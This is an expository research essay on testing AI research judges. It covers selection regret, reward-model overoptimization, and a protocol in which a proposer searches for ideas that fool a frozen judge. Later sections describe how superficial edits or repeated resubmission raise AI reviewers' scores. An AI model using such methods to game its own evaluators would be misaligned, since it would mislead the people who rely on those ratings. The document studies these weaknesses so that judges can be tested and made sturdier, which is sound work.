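Bansal and colleagues give a formula that links prediction to choice. If predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho=\sqrt{R^2}$, the idea with the highest prediction achieves on average a fraction $\rho$ of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. The expected regret is therefore

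$$\mathbb{E}[R]=(1-\rho)\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ideas' values and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For five ideas, $m_5$ is about 1.16. Opus 5.5, with $\rho=0.7$, would have an expected regret of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 for Kimi K3 and 1.16 for a random choice. These are rough figures, because many of the ideas in the experiment had almost no effect, and outcomes with such a pattern may not fit a normal distribution.

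*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring regret directly. Its research agent writes machine-learning programs and improves them over 24 hours. At each step the agent proposes 15 candidates, and a judge picks one to run. For comparison, the researchers also built two versions that run all 15 and keep the best, without counting the extra time against the agent. They scored each version on 20 tasks, using a scale where 1 matches the best published result.

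| How the agent chooses a candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A judge reads the plans, code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| A judge also runs small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Runs all candidates, keeps the best on validation data | 0.748 |
| Runs all candidates, keeps the best on the hidden test | 0.759 |

The judge that only reads achieved about 42% of the improvement over random choice that came from running every candidate and using validation data. The judge with pilot experiments achieved about 70%. The remaining gap of 0.019 is not exactly a selection regret, because each choice affects which candidates the agent proposes next. A better judge could in principle beat always keeping the immediate best candidate, which may be a poor long-term plan.

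### rTaste: running all five proposals

In the tests above, the researchers chose the tasks, but *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) let the agents decide what to investigate. It gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing, with their code. For each paper, each model was asked to propose five small experiments alone and five as a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth made the final selection. One model refused one paper when working alone, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

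The procedure had five steps:

1. The agent reads the paper, searches the literature and registers five experiments. Each one has a hypothesis and a threshold that a stated measurement must pass.
2. The agent gives the probability that each experiment will pass its threshold, and ranks the five by how worthwhile they are.
3. Another model, which sees neither the forecasts nor the ranking, carries out each experiment within 45 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor.
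4. A fresh machine repeats the evaluation, and this result decides whether the experiment passed.
5. Three models audit each experiment and rank the set by the value of the evidence it produced.

Executors attempted every experiment, including those the agents ranked last, and 412 produced a result. Attempting them all matters because ideas can look better before they are tested. Kanke recalls a study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

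The agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the agent's ranking beat simply picking the experiment it had written down first by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The agent's first choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

The agents mostly kept the experiments in the order they had thought of them, and tended to think of obvious ones first. Kanke had each model list ten follow-ups to each paper without doing any research. The first experiment an agent wrote was on one of these lists in 61% of the sets, and the fifth in 35%. The first choice passed its threshold in 47% of the sets and the last choice in 29%, so the agents may have favoured experiments that were likely to work.

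Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that always forecast the pass rate from the other six papers. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five registrations did about as well as the agents, so their reading and search had no measurable benefit.

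These scores are hard to compare between agents because each agent set its own thresholds. The table therefore also includes $p(1-p)$, the score an agent would get by always forecasting its own pass rate, $p$. Nobody could know that rate in advance, but this score shows how hard each agent's outcomes were to predict.

| Agent | Share that passed | Always forecasting that share | Agent's Brier score |
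|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.16 | 0.120 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.21 | 0.169 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.24 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.25 | 0.199 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.21 | 0.251 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best Brier score, partly because most of its experiments failed and a low forecast was usually right. Opus 5.5 improved on its own constant forecast by at least as much as GPT-6 Astra did. An agent could get a nearly perfect Brier score by registering thresholds that no experiment could pass and forecasting failure each time.

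Passing a threshold is also a poor measure of success. For one paper, four sets included a test of the same claim. Three of the tests required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed, but three reviewing models classified all four results as supporting the claim.

Kanke reports how often the first choice was the favourite, but not how much value was lost when it wasn't. Because he ran every proposal and published the results, someone could estimate this regret from the auditors' value ratings. Those ratings run only from 0 to 3, so many options would tie.

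The ratings also come from models, and two of the three auditors were among the models under study. There was no human baseline. In a check with ten deliberately damaged experiments, the auditors' majority vote caught eight and flagged none of the originals. The auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher, as the agents did, so some of the agreement between the two may come from a shared preference for predictable work. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, and they might have ranked more carefully if only their first choice were going to run.

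### Choices without a correct answer

Some research choices have no known outcome to score against. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) offered eight models two possible next steps for a project, one recommended by the project's authors and one from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra used the recommendation as a reference point, not as the correct answer. They recorded whether each model chose it in both orders of presentation, chose the alternative in both, or changed its answer with the order.

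The models agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs and consistently chose the alternative on 15.0% to 36.2%. Different models often chose the same alternatives, and most of these choices persisted when Trehan and Chopra reworded the prompts. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers.

These results describe what the models prefer but do not rank the models by taste. A model that disagrees with the authors may have chosen the better project. To find out, researchers would have to pursue both projects and agree on how to value the outcomes.

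### What a high score can hide

A judge that predicts citations well may have learned what attracts attention instead of what is valuable. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years with few citations. Their judge also predicts peer-review scores, but those too measure how other researchers receive a paper. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by using experimental results, although winning on benchmarks is only one kind of value.

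The judge might also recognise famous research groups or fashionable subjects. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs of papers that had the same computer science professor as an author and came from the same subfield and the same three months. Another 245 pairs had closely matching topics, according to a model that compares the meaning of titles and abstracts. Training still raised the accuracy of both Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these tests, so fame, timing and broad topic are unlikely to explain most of what the judges learned. But the more cited of two papers by the same author is not necessarily the more valuable.

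Published work has already passed a filter, so even the lowest tier in the social science test consists of articles that a journal accepted, and the test includes no abandoned projects. In AI papers, a new method has usually beaten the older ones, since researchers might not have published it otherwise. A judge could exploit this by learning to recognise the newer method. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested the system on 33 pairs that compared an unpublished idea with an existing method, and it got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to unpublished ideas.

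A language model may also have read about a paper's success during training, before it is tested on predicting that success. To rule out direct exposure, Tong and colleagues looked separately at 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models they trained. Training raised accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, about the same gain as on the earlier papers. Bansal and colleagues largely avoid the problem by running new experiments, as does Kanke, although a model may still know of similar experiments.

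The ideas in most of these tests come from people who were not trying to please the judge. Wen and colleagues looked for superficial features that might sway their system. They had a language model suggest how the ideas the system preferred differed from those it rejected, and 289 of the suggested features were suitable for testing. On average, the system's accuracy was 81.3% when the better idea had the feature and 68.5% when the worse idea had it. The system was slightly biased towards complex and specialised ideas. For 255 of the 289 features, its accuracy was at least 62% even when the worse idea had the feature.

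This search covered only existing ideas, much as a tournament covers only the opponents who enter. Tests with ideas written by models have the same limit. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models overrate their own ideas, but those models wrote the ideas to change a program's score and received no reward for a favourable prediction. Tong and colleagues did introduce such a reward when they used one of their judges to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker.

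## Searching for proposals that fool a learned research judge

In a best-response test of a research judge, testers would freeze the judge, and a *proposer*, either a person or a program, would search for ideas that the judge rates highly. Researchers would then carry out the top-rated ideas and compare each rating with the result. Tong and colleagues froze one of their judges and trained Scientific Thinker against it, but nobody carried out Scientific Thinker's ideas.

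### From games to research

Each part of a game has a rough counterpart in this test:

| In a game | In research |
|---|---|
| Tested strategy | The frozen judge, with the rule that the laboratory runs the idea it rates highest |
| Opponent | The proposer |
| Legal moves | The proposals that the test's rules allow |
| Payoff | The true value of the idea that the judge picks |
| Game value | The true value of the best idea on the same list |
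| Exploitability | The largest selection regret that any allowed list can cause |
| Approximate best response | A proposer with a limited search budget |

If $J(L)$ is the idea that judge $J$ picks from a list $L$, and $v_i$ is the true value of idea $i$, the counterpart of exploitability is

$$E(J)=\max_{L}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\in L}v_i-v_{J(L)}\right]$$

where $L$ ranges over every list that the rules allow. Subtracting from the best value on the list has the same purpose as subtracting from the game value, so a proposer who offers only worthless ideas causes no regret. The list has to contain a better idea that the judge passes over. Any list that does this gives a lower bound on $E(J)$, as any legal opponent does in poker.

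The comparison with games is imperfect in several ways. A poker opponent gains whatever the player loses, but an experiment's result does not depend on anyone's interests, and most proposers want their ideas to work. The worst list may be one that no real proposer would write.

Measuring payoffs also takes a lot of time and labor. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, which took an average of 103 hours. Even then, people may disagree about what a result is worth. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.264 between human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper. It also cites an experiment at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which one committee rejected about half of the papers that another had accepted.

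Research proposals have no agreed rules like those that determine which moves are legal in poker, so testers must set their own. For example, they must decide whether to allow a proposal for a study that nobody could afford, or one that leaves out details the researcher would have to invent. Si and colleagues dropped one project because the idea was too vague to carry out as written.

Finally, the minimax theorem guarantees that some poker strategy has an exploitability of zero, but no similar theorem establishes the lowest regret a research judge can achieve. A proposal does not contain enough information to predict every result, so even the best possible judge will sometimes choose badly. A regret figure therefore needs a comparison, such as the regret of another judge or of a random choice from the same lists.

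### How selection inflates ratings

Suppose an idea's rating is the sum of its true value and an error, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Ratings then explain half the variance in true value, which is close to the $R^2$ of 0.49 that Bansal and colleagues measured for their best predictor.

The rating has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the highest rating among $n$ random ideas averages $\sqrt2\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is again the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. To find what the top-rated idea is worth, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If values and errors both average zero, an idea with rating $r$ has an expected value of

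$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid r]=r\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the values and errors. Here both variances are 1, so the idea is worth half its rating.

| Ideas searched | Top rating | True value of that idea | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Searching more ideas still raises the chosen idea's value from 1.77 to 2.72. But the rating overstates that value by a growing amount, and selection regret rises from about 0.7 to 1.1.

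Halving every rating would remove the overstatement but leave the regret unchanged, because the same idea would still rank first. A test should therefore measure both overstatement and regret.

A predictor can underestimate how much ideas differ in actual improvement and still overstate the ideas it ranks highest. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best predictor that Bansal and colleagues tested, predictions rose by only 0.61 points for each extra point of actual improvement. A laboratory that selects ideas by prediction needs the slope of actual improvement against predicted improvement, which is $R^2$ divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80. Each extra point of predicted improvement therefore corresponded to about 0.8 points of actual improvement, compared with about 0.6 for Kimi K3, the weakest predictor.

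### Why deliberate search can do worse

In a random sample of proposals, a high rating is evidence both that a proposal is good and that the judge has overrated it. A deliberate search for high ratings can increase the judge's error without finding better proposals.

A proposer could write 10,000 descriptions of one idea with an average value of 0. If each description has an independent error, the highest-rated one gets about 3.85. The highest-rated of 100 different ideas gets 3.55, so a judge comparing the two would usually pick the reworded idea and lose 1.77 in value. In practice, descriptions of one idea would get similar ratings, so rewording would gain less than this.

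A search can also find types of ideas that the judge rates unreliably. Suppose that one idea in 100 is of an unusual type, with the same spread of true values but rating errors five times as large. In a sample of 100, the top-rated idea is usually an ordinary one, and its value averages about 1.4. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100 unusual ideas, and one of them nearly always gets the top rating, about 12.8, but its value averages only 0.5, so the larger search gives a worse result. A proposer that had learned to recognise the unusual type could get an equally bad result with only 100 ideas.

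### Overoptimization of reward models

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers from a language model people will prefer. Developers use reward models to choose between answers or to train the language model. *Overoptimization* occurs when further search raises the reward model's score but lowers the true quality of the answers.

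Human ratings would have been too expensive for the experiments Gao and colleagues wanted to run in 2022, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth instead. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of $n$ answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the score from the large model first rose and later fell.

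For best-of-$n$ selection, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures the amount of search, $\alpha$ its initial benefit and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of a search of 60,000.

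The selection model with normal errors cannot produce such a fall, because in that model a higher rating always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which correspond to the unusual ideas in the example above. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped improving them. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores.

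Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more search a judge can support if it learns from more comparisons. They prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed values, the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true values, $M$ is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current question. $K$ measures the amount of search and equals $d^2$ for best-of-$n$ selection.

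This limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. Wen and colleagues trained a research judge on 6,000 pairs, and Tong and colleagues trained one on about 720,000. With $p=1$, this increase raises the limit by only 23%. The limit also stops rising once the search covers about $5pM$ candidates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, searching up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 questions. The best true score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation between reward models. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The true scores again came from another language model, and the answers were not research proposals.

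Developers can slow overoptimization by collecting new labels during the search and retraining the judge on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should reduce the harm from unfamiliar answers, but not the usual effect of selecting answers partly for random errors in their scores.

### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues gave Scientific Thinker 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025 and had it write several follow-up ideas for each. A small version of their citation judge compared every pair of ideas for the same paper. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

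Three general language models then compared ideas the generator wrote before and after training, for 200 other papers, and voted on which had more potential impact. The trained generator's idea won the vote for 81.5% of the papers when the generator had 30 billion parameters, and for 76.5% when it was smaller. The results were similar for papers from later in 2025.

Using different models for training and evaluation helps rule out errors peculiar to the training judge, but language models may share some preferences. Tong and colleagues trained another copy of the larger generator with a judge that had never learned to predict citations, and that copy's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. This suggests either that the models do share preferences or that most of the improvement doesn't depend on training the judge to predict citations.

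Tong and colleagues acknowledge that without experiments, these votes may not reflect the ideas' real impact. The generator may have learned to write better ideas, to describe ideas more attractively, or both. To find out which, researchers would have to implement a sample of its ideas from before and after training.

### Ratings before and after execution

Si and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ideas from people and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts in language processing had scored the written ideas in an earlier study. Each of the 43 researchers chose topics and received a random idea from them, without being told whether it came from the AI system (24 ideas) or a person (19 ideas). They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

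| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas' final averages were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

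Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Once they could see the results, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had overlooked. Six AI ideas had also originally included human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

In the selection model, errors average zero for every kind of idea. Here, experts overrated the AI ideas by one to two points but hardly overrated the human ones, except on the overall score. A proposer that writes like the AI system would therefore have an advantage even before searching. Scores before and after execution were also weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative, so choosing the most exciting AI proposals would not have helped.

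The judges were human, all the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. The size of the gap may differ for current systems.

### AI reviewers under pressure

Two 2026 studies tested whether automated editing can raise the scores that AI reviewers give to papers. Hatzel and colleagues used 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences. After several rounds of superficial edits, scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the reviewer scored the unedited papers again, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%. The effect of editing was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller when more extensive changes were allowed.

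*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single automated rewrite of 60 conference papers raised average scores from all three AI reviewers tested. Hatzel and colleagues used similar instructions but left out the parts that might have changed a paper's content, and they found no significant effect. Part of the earlier increase may therefore have come from changes to the content.

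Neither study had people review the edited papers, so the higher scores could partly reflect clearer writing. Hatzel and colleagues also found that when four openly available models each reviewed the same papers three times, at least one score differed for 40.5% of the papers. A proposer could therefore raise a rating by submitting the same text repeatedly and keeping the best score.

### How hard proposers will search

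One argument for worst-case testing is that a research agent optimises against its own judge. An agent that writes many ideas and runs only those its judge rates highest is already searching for high ratings, and training a generator on those ratings searches much more intensively. Si and colleagues suggest using models that predict research outcomes in both ways.

A counterargument is that worst-case tests are too pessimistic because nobody is trying to fool the judge. Experiments by Foster and colleagues support this. Their agent improved even though the same language model wrote and judged the 15 candidates at each step. With a judge that only read the proposals, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it otherwise reached in 24. In separate tests, giving the judge more candidates led to better choices.

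The predictors that Bansal and colleagues tested also usually got the direction of a change right, even though the proposers had designed half of the ideas to fail and described those ideas as if they were honest proposals. But the proposers never saw the predictions, so they could not learn which descriptions misled the predictors.

Overoptimization does not require an intention to deceive, which weakens the argument from motives. Best-of-$n$ selection only picks the answer with the highest score, yet in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it lowered the true score once $n$ was large enough. The amount of search matters more than intent. An agent that chooses among 15 ideas, runs its choice and sees the result has little opportunity to exploit the judge's errors, so average results are a reasonable guide. If a generator trains on thousands of ratings without seeing any results, the judge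 needs to be tested against deliberate search.

### Tasks with a cheap exact check

Worst-case tests matter less if an agent can check every candidate quickly and exactly. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a computer can often measure a program's speed in seconds. A misleading rating from the judge may waste some computing time, but it cannot make the checker accept a false proof. Testers can also measure the judge's regret directly by checking every item on a list. But a proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and a program may be fast only on the inputs used to time it.

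Most machine-learning research has an objective score but can't be checked quickly, because training a model can take days. Small pilot experiments, which improved Foster and colleagues' agent, can partly make up for this. On pairs of past solutions, frontier models that only read the proposals picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time. A judge that could also run experiments was right 79% of the time with five minutes of computing and 84% with four hours. A judge that relies on pilot results should also be harder to mislead by wording alone.

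There is no exact check on the choice of research problem. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it was worth proving. The value of an answer may depend on what other researchers do with it years later. Testers can still ask a panel to rate the value of the results, but they will be measuring regret by that panel's standards.

### A test protocol

The following protocol compares deliberate search with random sampling and with ordinary ideas:

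1. Freeze the judge, including its instructions and any sources it can consult. Before the search begins, publish the rules for proposals, the cost limit for each experiment and the measure of success.
2. Have a proposer write a large pool of ideas without seeing any ratings. Draw 25 at random as a control group.
3. Divide the rest of the pool into 25 batches of 100. Have the judge rate every idea, and take the top-rated one from each batch. These are the *sampled winners*.
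4. Run 25 separate searches in which a proposer sees the judge's ratings and uses them to improve its ideas. Allow 100 ratings per search, and take the top-rated idea from each. These are the *searched winners*.
5. Have the judge rate all 75 ideas again in new sessions, so that a lucky score does not count as a lasting error.
6. Give the ideas in random order to people or programs that do not know their source or rating. Carry out every idea, repeat the measurements and count failures as results.

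The control group shows how far ratings and results differ for ordinary ideas. The sampled winners show how much of the overstatement comes from selection alone. If the searched winners have similar ratings to the sampled winners but worse results, the proposer has found errors in the judge that random sampling would rarely find.

To estimate regret, the testers can put each searched winner on a list with one sampled winner and let the judge choose. If $v_c$ is the value of its choice and $v_o$ the value of the other idea, then

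$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ge\mathbb{E}[v_o-v_c]$$

because the better of the two ideas is worth at least as much as the one the judge rejected. Averaging this difference over the 25 lists avoids the upward bias that comes from treating the best noisy result as the best idea. A negative average gives no useful bound.

With 25 ideas in each group, the selection model gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.4 for the difference in average value between the two sets of winners. If measurement noise is as large as the spread in true values, the margin is about ±0.7. With either margin, the comparison could detect a loss like the 1.77 in the rewording example, but not a slight weakness.

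The cost depends mostly on the experiments. In Kanke's study, proposing and running a small experiment cost an average of $3 to $5, so 75 of them would cost a few hundred dollars. Seventy-five projects like those in Si and colleagues' study, at 103 hours each, would take about 7,700 hours and cost about $200,000 in pay, not counting reviewing and computing.

The results of a precise proposal depend less on who carries it out. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two models' results differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the larger differences came from open-ended ideas or faulty implementations.

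The report should give the number of ratings and amount of compute used in each search, the proposer's access to the judge, and the original rating, repeat rating and result for every idea. It should also give the average overstatement for each group, the bound on regret, the margins of error and the number of failures. Repeating the searched group with 10,000 ratings would show whether the judge becomes less reliable when the search is larger.

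If the searched winners do as well as the sampled ones, the test has found no special weakness at that budget, but a better proposer might still find one. If the developers retrain the judge on the failures, they need to freeze the new version and search again, since it may still be vulnerable to new attacks, as KataGo was after retraining.
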